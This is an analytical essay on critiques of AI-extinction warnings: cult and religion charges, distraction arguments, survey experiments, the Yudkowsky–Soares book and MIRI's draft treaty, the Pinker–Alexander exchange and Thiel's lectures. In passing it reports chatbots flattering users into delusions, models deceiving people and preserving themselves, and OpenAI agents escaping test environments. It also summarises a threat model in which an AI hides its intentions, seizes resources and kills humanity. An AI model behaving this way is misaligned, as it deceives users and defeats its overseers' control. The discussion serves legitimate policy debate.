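Torres says that accelerationists and doomers imagine the same future, in which people become digital, live forever and colonise space, but differ on how likely AGI is to kill everybody first. In the Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres asks readers to picture a map of ideologies five feet square. Accelerationism and effective altruism would be about an inch apart, and AI ethics, which covers worker exploitation and biased algorithms, would be three feet from both.

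Torres also calls the bundle a religion for atheists. In Torres's account, some twentieth-century atheists missed the hope that religion had offered and created substitutes for it. Technology would give them eternal life, and if they died too early, a company called Alcor could freeze their bodies for a later resurrection. AGI would be a God they built themselves, or a demon if it turned on them. Some of these people would not take the comparison as an insult. Goertzel himself wrote that future technology would achieve "most of the promises of religions". Gebru adds that this "secular religion" suits billionaires because it gives them a reason to worry about saving humanity in the far future and lets them ignore how they treat their workers.

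Brennan accepts part of this. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to shape it. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would also notice what they share, such as support for elections, free speech and equal laws. The term can help an outsider follow a confusing argument. But Brennan complains that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI and don't want to become posthuman. As for religion, Brennan says that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving the world, and that if this is enough to make a religion, "I'm all for religion".

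Torres's map places people by the future they hope for. If it placed them by what they want governments to do, Andreessen and Yudkowsky would be at opposite edges. Torres would be much nearer to Yudkowsky, because Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, and perhaps a permanent one, according to Brennan.

It is also somewhat unclear who counts as a TESCREAList. In the 2023 article Torres first defines the term as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". People who meet the first definition might reasonably be said to share a faith, but the second covers anybody who reads LessWrong and gives money to an effective altruist charity. Gebru and Torres's list of wealthy sympathisers includes Jaan Tallinn, who funds AI safety work, Andreessen, who campaigns against it, and Peter Thiel, who now associates warnings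 about AI risk with the Antichrist.

Hinton and Bengio are even harder to fit into this account, since Gebru herself says that neither came from the bundle. She recalls that Bengio talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and was then "in full-blown Doomer mode", and she suspects that some scientists want to feel important. She may be right about some, but Bengio could equally have heard a good argument, and only examining his reasons would show which. Gebru's explanation is as hard to falsify as Andreessen's remark that the cult had "pulled in" experts. It also leaves out the many people with no connection to Silicon Valley who have signed warnings, such as heads of state and bishops.

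### "The cult of AI" in Washington and Brussels

Nathalie Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026) presents the theory to people who write technology policy. Colleagues in civil society had told her the acronym put them off, so she uses "the cult of AI" instead. She thinks policy staff avoid the subject because talk of uploading minds and merging with machines is too bizarre for polite company, and that they assume it can't be important because their superiors don't mention it. Until 2025 she felt the same way and saw no reason to debate kooks, but she changed her mind because "the kooks are now in power".

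Her main example is Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX went public in June 2026 after telling investors that the industry was close to AGI. This is good evidence that such ideas attract investment, but weaker evidence of sincere belief, because a company selling shares has a reason to describe a glorious future.

Maréchal and Andreessen also apply the word "cult" to nearly opposite groups. Hers wants to build AGI as fast as possible, while his wants to ban it, so a reader can't tell from the label alone which policies a critic opposes. Treaty advocates do partly share one belief that Maréchal attributes to her cult, that AI is the most transformative technology of all time and that people can only adapt to it. They mostly accept the first half, but a treaty would be pointless if the second half were true.

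In *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, Wallens (2026) extended the theory in October to former employees who had warned the public about AI. She allows that their motives may vary but still traces the warnings to TESCREAL. She asks why the companies don't shut their systems down if extinction is imminent. That is a good question for a chief executive, but we can learn little from it about an employee who has already resigned and may be asking the same thing.

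### The argument that extinction talk is a distraction

These critics also make a practical complaint, which could be right even without a shared faith. In June 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later the Washington Post quoted critics who said that claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts.

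Natasha Lennard (2026) made the complaint again in her Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, after Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown that September. She does not claim to know whether the executives were sincere, but says "millenarian narratives" are convenient for them either way. She finds the timing suspicious because Americans across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. The timing proves little, though, since executives have been giving such warnings since at least 2023. Lennard also considers whether they were hyping their products to attract investors, but notes that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of warnings.

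*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, gives a more careful version of the argument. It takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the way some longtermists rank them, which is to multiply the number of lives at stake by the change in the probability of the risk. Bostrom has estimated that 10⁵⁸ digital people could live in the future. A project that cut the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would therefore be worth 10⁴⁶ lives on average. Saving everyone alive today would be worth about 10¹⁰, so anyone who accepts this calculation can never put a present injustice first.

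Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities are personal guesses about something that has never happened. They also think the calculation leaves no room for human rights, which governments are not supposed to trade away for a larger benefit elsewhere. These objections to the calculation are strong, but most people who fear AI don't need it, because they think the danger is fairly large and fairly close. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median answer was a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Five percent of the people now alive is 400 million. That 5 percent is also a guess, so the first objection still applies, but people can be alarmed by it without caring about digital descendants. Brennan concludes that the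 real disagreement is about the facts, because AI deserves more attention than climate change if it may kill everyone within 30 years, but not otherwise.

Loi and colleagues also say that longtermists focus on risks that "don't threaten current business models". That may be true of much safety research inside companies, but a treaty against superintelligence would directly threaten the leading labs' plans.

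### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and ideology and registered their hypotheses in advance.

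Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that only the content would differ. One group of participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. In February, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

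The extinction headlines slightly raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in February and by a smaller amount in June that may have been due to chance. In June, participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

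One exception came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests a few differences will look real by chance. After they corrected for this, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (0.051, against 0.05). When they tested for it again in June with a larger sample, they found no effect. Reading about extinction may still slightly reduce concern about how serious present harms are, but a large reduction looks unlikely.

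The finding is weak evidence about legislators. A survey respondent can give high scores to both bias and extinction, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has one afternoon fewer for facial recognition. Participants also saw a handful of headlines once, whereas politicians have heard these warnings for years from lobbyists, donors and their own staff. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cites the experiments to say that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes too far. Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

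Loi and colleagues do have some evidence about politicians. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, placed an adviser in the office of US Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's forums on AI policy. This shows that the movement had access to politicians. Showing that it distracted them would require comparing agendas, bills and budgets from before and after the 2023 warnings and finding that work on present harms had shrunk. The $336 million that Open Philanthropy has given to AI safety research doesn't show distraction either, because without concern about AI risk the money might have gone to malaria nets rather than AI ethics.

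### Common rules and separate campaigns

The critics' and the treaty advocates' stated positions overlap a good deal. Torres's moratorium would go at least as far as the halt PauseAI wants. Torres criticises Yudkowsky for accepting military strikes to enforce a halt, and Brennan asks how else it could be enforced. States have gentler tools, such as inspections and sanctions, but anyone who supports a worldwide halt has to say what happens when those fail. Gebru and Torres's engineering argument could also lead to a strict international rule. If developers had to name a system's purpose and prove it safe for that purpose before release, nobody could lawfully release an AGI, and the rule would not need to mention extinction. Treaty advocates already want national regulators to license and audit advanced systems.

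The groups have different priorities for the near future. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, Gebru and her colleagues published a one-page reply asking for action on synthetic text that pollutes public information, on exploited workers, and on the use of AI against refugees and in false arrests. Gebru would make companies prove they had permission to use people's data, and she thinks existing agencies could regulate much of what the companies do. AlgorithmWatch wants assessments of how AI affects fundamental rights and "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". These measures are compatible with a treaty, but most don't require one.

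Treaty advocates also have a practical reason to take up these causes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

Cooperation has nevertheless been difficult. Gebru saw the pause letter as part of a cycle in which the same rich men announce an apocalypse and then found another AI company, as Musk did after signing, rather than as a flawed proposal from potential allies. Loi and colleagues write that while longtermist methods dominate, "genuine dialogue remains impossible". That is an odd condition for a treaty, since states often sign the same text for different reasons and no one would have to accept Bostrom's arithmetic to support inspections. The Red Lines organisers had already left out the word "extinction" to win over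 heads of state. That might not win over Gebru, who objects to the people behind such warnings as much as to their wording.

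## The 2025 book that calls for a treaty and the charge of secular end-times belief

The organisers of the September 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines* avoided the word "extinction" so that more leaders would sign. That same month, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title literally. Some critics replied that they had written a prophecy, or at best a worldview, rather than an argument.

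### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares start by saying that companies grow AI rather than build it. The makers of a language model adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Engineers who build a television know what each part does, but nobody fully understands how a model's numbers produce its behaviour.

They argue that an AI grown in this way will probably end up with goals its makers didn't intend. For example, evolution favoured humans who looked for energy-rich food, but humans later invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. Sigal Samuel, who reviewed the book for Vox, gives a more recent example. Some chatbots have flattered users into believing they were messiahs or had discovered a new kind of mathematics. No company trained its chatbot to do this, and the flattery continued after companies tried to reduce it.

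The third step is that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from having more resources and fewer people able to interfere. A superintelligence could therefore have a reason to get rid of humanity without hating anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that it would succeed, and spend one of the book's three parts on a story about a fictional AI named Sable. Finally, they say that humanity would not get a second attempt, which is Yudkowsky's longstanding objection to trial and error.

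The conclusion depends on all five steps. Someone who gives each step a 90 percent chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the conclusion a 59 percent chance. To reach 95 percent, each step needs to be about 99 percent likely. Soares told Samuel his figure was "above 95 percent", and Yudkowsky has said 99.5 percent. They can answer that an AI would need only one way to win. That is a decent defence of the fourth step, but it doesn't rule out that someone will first learn to read or steer an AI's goals. Still, a 59 percent chance would be more than enough to justify a treaty.

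### What the treaty would ban and who would inspect

MIRI has since turned the demand into a draft agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and ban some research. People could keep using today's safe applications. They concede that the political will does not yet exist.

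The draft has fifteen articles, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The first, which MIRI modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bars states from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. Later articles limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, it uses. A run above 10²² FLOP would require monitoring, and a run above 10²⁴ would be illegal. The limit for post-training, or further training of an existing model, is 10²³. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the treaty would prohibit another training run of that size.

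Inspectors cannot count operations unless they know where the chips are, so the draft on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also covers hardware. *Article II* sets the threshold at a cluster with the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost around $30,000 each in 2025. The book suggests a stricter limit of eight top chips. The arithmetic behind the treaty's threshold is fairly sensible. Sixteen H100s can perform at most 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach the level that requires monitoring and two years to reach the level that is banned. Real clusters run well below full speed and would take longer.

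Under *Article V*, states would gather their chips in declared facilities, where others could monitor their use or check that they were off. Intelligence agencies probably know where the largest data centres are already. An international agency, the ISIA, would oversee each country's work on smaller ones. States could also watch one another by satellite, thermal imaging and intercepted signals. *Article IV* would let the agency approve exceptions, possibly including runs above the 10²⁴ limit, which would give its officials considerable power.

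Members would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on countries outside the treaty, though they would not have to enforce it themselves. The quoted phrase could cover anything from sanctions to air strikes. Samuel reports that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept bombing data centres if necessary, as Yudkowsky had proposed in Time in 2023. The treaty's diplomatic wording probably still allows this as a last resort.

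The drafters give precedents for most of this. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed ships for scrapping by name, and the 1991 START treaty limited each side to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, one of the drafters adds the conventions on biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The speaker argues that these precedents show the plan isn't crazy, but warns against concluding that it would be normal. That is about right, because a training run is harder for inspectors to see than a battleship. It is a calculation inside a building that may also host ordinary business software.

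*Article II* specifies a minimum bandwidth between servers, a kind of detail prophets rarely give. The detail shows that the drafters expect human action to make a difference, but it can't show whether the fear behind the treaty is reasonable, because people can plan carefully for a danger that doesn't exist.

### Reviewers who saw a worldview or a prophecy

Samuel's review is the most careful version of the complaint. She is trained in philosophy and can usually tell which of two rival arguments is stronger, but with this book she couldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares's case seemed alarmingly good while she read it, but when she turned to people who see AI as a normal technology like electricity, theirs seemed good too. She compared this to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit but never both at once. She concluded that these were two worldviews, each with its own assumptions, values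 and ways of reading evidence.

The headline applies the phrase "selling a worldview" only to the doomers, but Samuel's article treats their opponents the same way, so her diagnosis gives no reason to prefer the opponents. A worldview can also have arguments behind it. Samuel herself says that readers have to pull each story apart and check the pieces, as they would with an argument.

The best evidence in her review for a resemblance to faith is how certain Yudkowsky and Soares are. Soares objected even to the word "risk", arguing that nobody talks about "gravity risk" in a car heading for a cliff. Hinton, who is also worried about AI, puts the risk at about 10 percent over 30 years if governments do not regulate it strongly. But Yudkowsky originally wanted to speed up superintelligence and changed his mind after studying the problem, which is consistent with responding to evidence, though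 a critic could call it a conversion.

New Humanist, a British magazine for secular readers, called Yudkowsky "the internet's prophet of AI doom" in its Winter 2025 edition. The article suggests that some advocates treat the prevention of extinction as what psychologists call a sacred value, a commitment that people will not trade against anything else. This is hard to tell from the outside. If someone thinks that everyone will otherwise die, an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits will also favour almost any remedy. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the person would ever lift the ban. Scher and colleagues would, once developers could proceed without the risks they list, so the commitment is conditional at least on paper. (At 99.5 percent certainty, Yudkowsky might take some persuading that the time had come.)

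The magazine also warns that frightened legislators may pass sweeping laws, which may remain in force after the fear has passed. That is a good reason to include expiry dates and judicial review in a treaty, whether or not its supporters sound religious.

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) revived the word "cult" in *The cult of AI armageddon*. She focused on effective altruism, which she describes as a rich movement that turns ethics into "a kind of nerdy accounting system". She says that its followers fund or have funded several AI companies, and that their moral code permits lying for the greater good. She also reports a growing suspicion that the whole scare about misbehaving AI is a psychological operation.

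The financial ties are real, but the theory that the book serves Anthropic's investors fits poorly with its argument, since Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop Anthropic along with everyone else. And if effective altruists' supposed willingness to lie makes every warning from them suspect, it would make every reassurance from them suspect too, so readers would still have to look at the evidence about the machines.

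In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He writes that the public has been "groomed for years" to accept it, that people treated Stephen Hawking's "prophecies" with "guru-like gravitas", and that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's claims came from. Ball thinks replies to such claims should address their framing rather than their probabilities.

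His question about origins is fairer than it may look. Most people can't check an argument about neural networks, so they believe it because experts do. If companies had picked and promoted those experts, their agreement would be weaker evidence. But Ball's own history counts against his explanation, since he cites the physicist Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and neither man worked for an AI company.

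Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. These researchers may also have absorbed a popular story, and they benefit if their field seems important, but because most of them have no ties to a company, it is hard to treat their fear as company marketing.

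### Pinker and Alexander

The most prominent argument of that autumn was between the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. He accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people feared AI because they were male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" made them untrustworthy, and that they were paranoid. Like the cult label, such remarks would wrongly explain a belief by the kind of person who holds it.

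Pinker turned down the debate in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), writing that such events reward clever insults. He apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's integrity, but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips.

Pinker's objections concern the evidence for the doomers' forecast and would apply whether or not their beliefs resembled a religion. He argues that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit, from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He also asks what the odds of extinction are based on. Robbins (2026) reports in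 *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that Alexander has put the chance between one in five and one in three, and that Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points". The summary of Pinker's interview with Michael Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, opens with the same questions.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered that his case needs no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be better still, and that nobody has a good argument for improvement stopping just short of human level. He also reviewed Pinker's doubts, in 2022, that larger models would fix simple failures of arithmetic and, in 2023, that chatbots would improve exponentially. The arithmetic failures soon disappeared, and by the time Alexander wrote, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes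 problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Against the idea that skills are separate, he noted that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecast politics best.

Alexander is right about the forecasts. But Pinker's point about observation still holds, because taking over the world, unlike proving a theorem, probably requires experiments. How many experiments a superintelligence would need, and whether people would notice them, are questions about the fourth step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that neither Pinker's failed predictions nor the Navier–Stokes proof resolves.

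Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, then turned to Alexander's own record. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario with one ending in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker pointed out that Alexander and his co-authors had given 2027, then about six weeks away, as the most likely date for the crucial advances, though he granted that their median dates were somewhat later.

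Robbins, judging the exchange in the voice of Ayn Rand, finds that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it without banning it. Pinker also signed a statement in November that called Anthropic unsafe. Neither was defending the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want, so a win for Alexander would not have supported their book's case for one.

An older argument of Pinker's comes closer to the religious charge. In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he writes that "Doomsday is hot" and lists decades of dread about overpopulation, resource shortages, pollution and nuclear war, to which people had lately added nanobots and robots that enslave humanity. The essay appeared with photographs of placards that announced the end of the world in 1934, 1964, 2011 and 2017. Pinker's argument is about the track record of doomsday predictions, although the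 photographs suggest religion.

### Geraci, Singler and Croft on religion in AI

Scholars of religion had studied the resemblance long before the book. In his 2008 paper *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci compared ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing with popular books on robotics and AI by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others. The ancient writers felt alienated from the world and expected God to end history, create a new world and resurrect people in glorious bodies. The AI writers expected people to upload their minds into machines and live in a virtual paradise, and they believed that evolution, rather than God, guaranteed this future.

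Geraci was writing about optimists. Yudkowsky and Soares don't guarantee a paradise, and the default future in their book is death for everyone. Yudkowsky does still see a paradise as possible. He told Samuel that superintelligence is humanity's only real hope of settling the galaxies, if someone can work out how to control it first, but he expects people to fail at that engineering problem.

Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, similarly compared the Singularity with the Rapture in a 2026 debate hosted by a British centre for religion in the media. The Rapture is the belief among some American Christians that God will lift chosen people up to heaven at the end of the world. In the technological version, superintelligence frees people from their bodies. Singler also said that stories of AI disaster often include a new order that rises from the ruins of the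 old one. Her account appears in The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026).

The parallel with the rapture fits Kurzweil better than it fits *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns of a catastrophe that no one survives. Singler's remarks on the purpose of prophecy apply to both. She says that prophets of doom criticised how people were behaving at the time, and that warnings about AI can likewise criticise the people who build it. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably accept that description, but add that they also believe their prediction.

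Steven Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford who worked on AI in the House of Lords, replied that apocalyptic language does not make the risks unreal. He said that political leaders had failed for a decade to take warnings seriously, while AI spread into warfare, health care and education faster than anyone could debate it. His reply refutes a blanket dismissal of AI risk. It gives much less support to Yudkowsky and Soares, because the real danger that an AI weapon will kill the wrong people is little evidence about extinction. Singler wanted people to ask why they keep describing AI as either salvation or annihilation, and had not said that the dangers were imaginary.

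Religion News Service published another comparison, this one of motives. It suggests that some believers find talk about the end of the world reassuring because they are on the side of the power that will bring it about. Some people in AI may feel something similar and conclude that they should control the dangerous technology themselves. This could well describe a few heads of AI companies. But it doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who chose the word "anyone" for their title because they think the technology isn't safe in anyone's hands.

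### Does the resemblance count against the warnings?

In the Social Science Research Council essay on AI doom, the writer compares the warnings with older apocalypses and concludes that the similarities make the warnings "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as a sign of ancient anxieties. Most critics only hint at this conclusion.

In its simple form, the charge of secular end-times belief commits the genetic fallacy, since AI could be dangerous even if religious beliefs about the end of the world had shaped everyone who first worried about it.

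The resemblance is better used as evidence than as proof. Most past predictions of doom were false, so AI warnings that resemble them may deserve less trust. Whether this argument works depends on whether false warnings look apocalyptic more often than true ones.

Suppose someone starts by giving the warning a 10 percent chance of being true, which is the figure that more than half of the surveyed researchers met or exceeded. Those are odds of 1:9. Now suppose that 80 percent of false warnings look apocalyptic but only 40 percent of true ones do. The resemblance is then twice as likely if the warning is false, so the odds fall to 1:18, or about 5 percent. The same starting point gives different answers under other assumptions:

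| True warnings that look apocalyptic | False warnings that look apocalyptic | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 1:18 | about 5% |
| 100% | 100% | 1:9 | 10% |
| 100% | 80% | 1:7.2 | about 12% |

In the second row, the resemblance to end-times belief doesn't change how believable the warning is. A warning that everyone may die has to describe a final catastrophe, whether or not it is true, so that feature alone can't separate true warnings from false ones. In the third row, the resemblance makes the warning slightly more believable.

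Critics would do better to look for features that a true warning wouldn't need, such as a leader whose word settles disputes, a chosen group that escapes, or a date that moves whenever it passes. Finding these would be some evidence against the warning. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that a chosen group will escape. A defender could fairly admit that Yudkowsky has great personal authority among his followers, but that is more a reason to distrust their agreement with him than to distrust the argument.

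Even the 5 percent result would not settle the policy question. To lower the estimate from 10 percent to 1 percent, the resemblance would have to be eleven times as likely in a false warning as in a true one, and nobody has shown anything close to that. The same factor of two would hardly affect people who are already sure, since it would lower Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent only to 99 percent.

A critic who lowers AI researchers' risk estimates because their warnings sound like religion may also be counting the same fact twice. The researchers know about the resemblance, and some may have already lowered their estimates because of it.

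### Which failed predictions to compare

The track-record argument relies on a list of earlier predictions, and its result depends heavily on who chooses them. If the list contains only religious dates for the end of the world, the failure rate is 100 percent. But the people who set those dates relied on scripture or revelation, while Yudkowsky and Soares rely on claims about how companies train software, so a shared conclusion isn't a very good reason to group them together.

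Secular fears are a closer comparison. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes how, after the First World War, nearly every Western thinker came to fear that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Civilisation survived, so the prediction was strictly false. But the next world war killed tens of millions and ended with two atomic bombs. A government that had ignored the fear because it sounded apocalyptic would have made a terrible mistake.

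People also prevent some predicted disasters by acting on the warnings. Scientists warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, states banned the chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, and the worst damage never came, so that warning counts as a success. Treaty advocates hope their warning will succeed in the same way, which would make it hard to prove afterwards that they had been right.

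One could instead group predictions by the record of the field that made them. Climate scientists do well on this test. Of 17 projections from older climate models, ten closely matched the warming that followed. AI researchers do badly, at least for the twentieth century, when they promised far more than they delivered and funders lost patience in the 1970s and again in the early 1990s. But those researchers overestimated how fast AI would improve, and since 2019 sceptics have made the bigger mistakes by underestimating it. A poor record on timing is also weak evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence once it existed.

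*Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) gave a sensible answer to Pinker's list of failed predictions years before the quarrel with Alexander. Many mistaken predictions do not by themselves justify dismissing every new one, and how much to spend on AI safety depends on whether the risk is serious. Past failures are a reason to demand a good argument for a new prediction, but not to reject it without reading the argument.

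The record of extinction warnings is also subject to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that survived to be counted. Nobody can look back on a correct prediction of human extinction. If many planets each received twenty extinction warnings over their history, and each warning had a 5 percent chance of being right, the inhabitants of about 36 percent of the planets would survive all twenty. Historians there would see only false alarms, just like historians on planets where the danger had always been zero.

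This weakens the track-record argument but doesn't refute it. Survival is still more likely on a safe planet than on a dangerous one, though philosophers disagree about how much that should reassure survivors. The bias also doesn't apply to predictions of smaller disasters. If someone had correctly predicted a famine that killed half of humanity, the other half would remember it. Many forecasts of smaller disasters have failed, which shows that clever people often exaggerate.

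### What would count against the book

A believer whose prophecy fails can always find a reason for the failure, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* says Yudkowsky and Soares have left themselves room to do the same. It argues that their book relies on parables and analogies where one would expect evidence, and that its premises are hard to pin down. The complaint about style is fair, since nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and parables can illustrate an argument but can't test it.

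The theory is hardest to test when an AI behaves well. In *AI 2027* the AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved" before it kills people. Anyone who expects this can dismiss good behaviour as cunning while still treating bad behaviour as a sign of danger. No behaviour could then count against the theory, a defect it would share with Andreessen's cult theory.

Yet some findings would count against the book. If researchers learned to read a model's goals from its internal numbers, and could then predict what it would do in new situations, the claim that nobody understands what companies are growing would be false. If safety methods that worked on weak models kept working unchanged on much stronger ones, the claim that people get only one try would look weaker. Good behaviour, such as years of capable models passing secret tests, would also be evidence as long as the models were too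 weak to hide a plan perfectly, though it would be weaker evidence than being able to see inside them.

The evidence so far is mixed, though recent events have given the sceptics little support. Bengio told New Humanist that there were early signs of models deceiving people and acting to preserve themselves, and the escape of OpenAI agents from their test environments in July 2026 was a further sign. But the book also predicts that misbehaviour will survive every attempt to fix it and will end in extinction. People noticed and stopped the July escape, which is consistent with LeCun's expectation that engineers will learn from failures.

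Sceptics, too, should say in advance what would change their minds. Pinker has already seen chatbots pass several of the tests he once thought they would fail. In his letter to Alexander, he said that he also appreciates bets but thinks people should make them on verifiable predictions. Such bets would suit this dispute well, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so people would have to bet on the signs that are supposed to come first.

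## Peter Thiel's lectures on AI regulation and the Antichrist

The investor Peter Thiel, a Christian, argues that people who want global limits on AI serve the Antichrist in the Christian account of the end of the world. Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, made the first outside investment in Facebook, and backed JD Vance before Vance entered politics. Andreessen and Stock insult AI safety advocates by comparing AI safety to a cult, which implies that its believers have stopped thinking, but Thiel does not object to belief itself.

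### The lectures and the leak

Thiel gave four talks of about two hours each at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco, starting on 15 September 2025. The Acts 17 Collective, a nonprofit that promotes Christianity in the technology industry, organised the series, which sold out before it began, according to Smith's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025). Tickets cost $200 and phones were forbidden, but someone recorded the talks. The Washington Post published extracts on 10 October, and AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) summarised them the same day.

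Thiel had already explained most of the lectures' argument on camera in October 2024 to Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. He developed its literary side in *Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay with Sam Wolfe that *First Things* published the same autumn as the lectures. The essay was the magazine's second most popular article of 2025, according to *Corrupting the Katechon* (Farrow, 2026). In Nashville in October 2026, Thiel again called AI regulation a step toward world government and accused Pope Leo XIV of exploiting fears of AI, according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026).

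### From fear to the Antichrist

Thiel told his San Francisco audience that by "Antichrist" he meant the most common version, an evil tyrant who appears in the end times. The Bible describes this tyrant as ruling the whole world, and Thiel asked how one person could, in practice, manage that in one lifetime.

Thiel had looked in fiction for an explanation of how the Antichrist could take over the world. In 1900 the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov published a short tale in which a charismatic "superman" comes to power in a united Europe. The English priest Robert Hugh Benson told a similar story a few years later in *Lord of the World*. Thiel admires both books but told Robinson that they share a plot hole: the Antichrist wins by giving hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember a word of. He thinks Solovyov and Benson could not come up with a better explanation because nobody in their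 time could imagine a weapon that might end the world.

Thiel's own answer begins with the fear that humans could destroy themselves, which began with the atomic bomb and has grown with engineered diseases and AI. He agrees that these technologies are dangerous, but says that a society that gives them up is in even more danger.

Thiel argues that frightened people ask for worldwide control because the dangers cross borders. His favourite example is *One World or None*, a 1946 film whose narrator calls United Nations control of atomic energy a matter of life and death. In Thiel's view, a ruler who promised safety in 1750 could not have asked for much in return, but people may now give up almost anything to prevent the end of the world.

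Thiel then says that worldwide control needs a world state. To stop AI, he says, a government would have to stop anyone anywhere from programming it, and so would in some sense have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".

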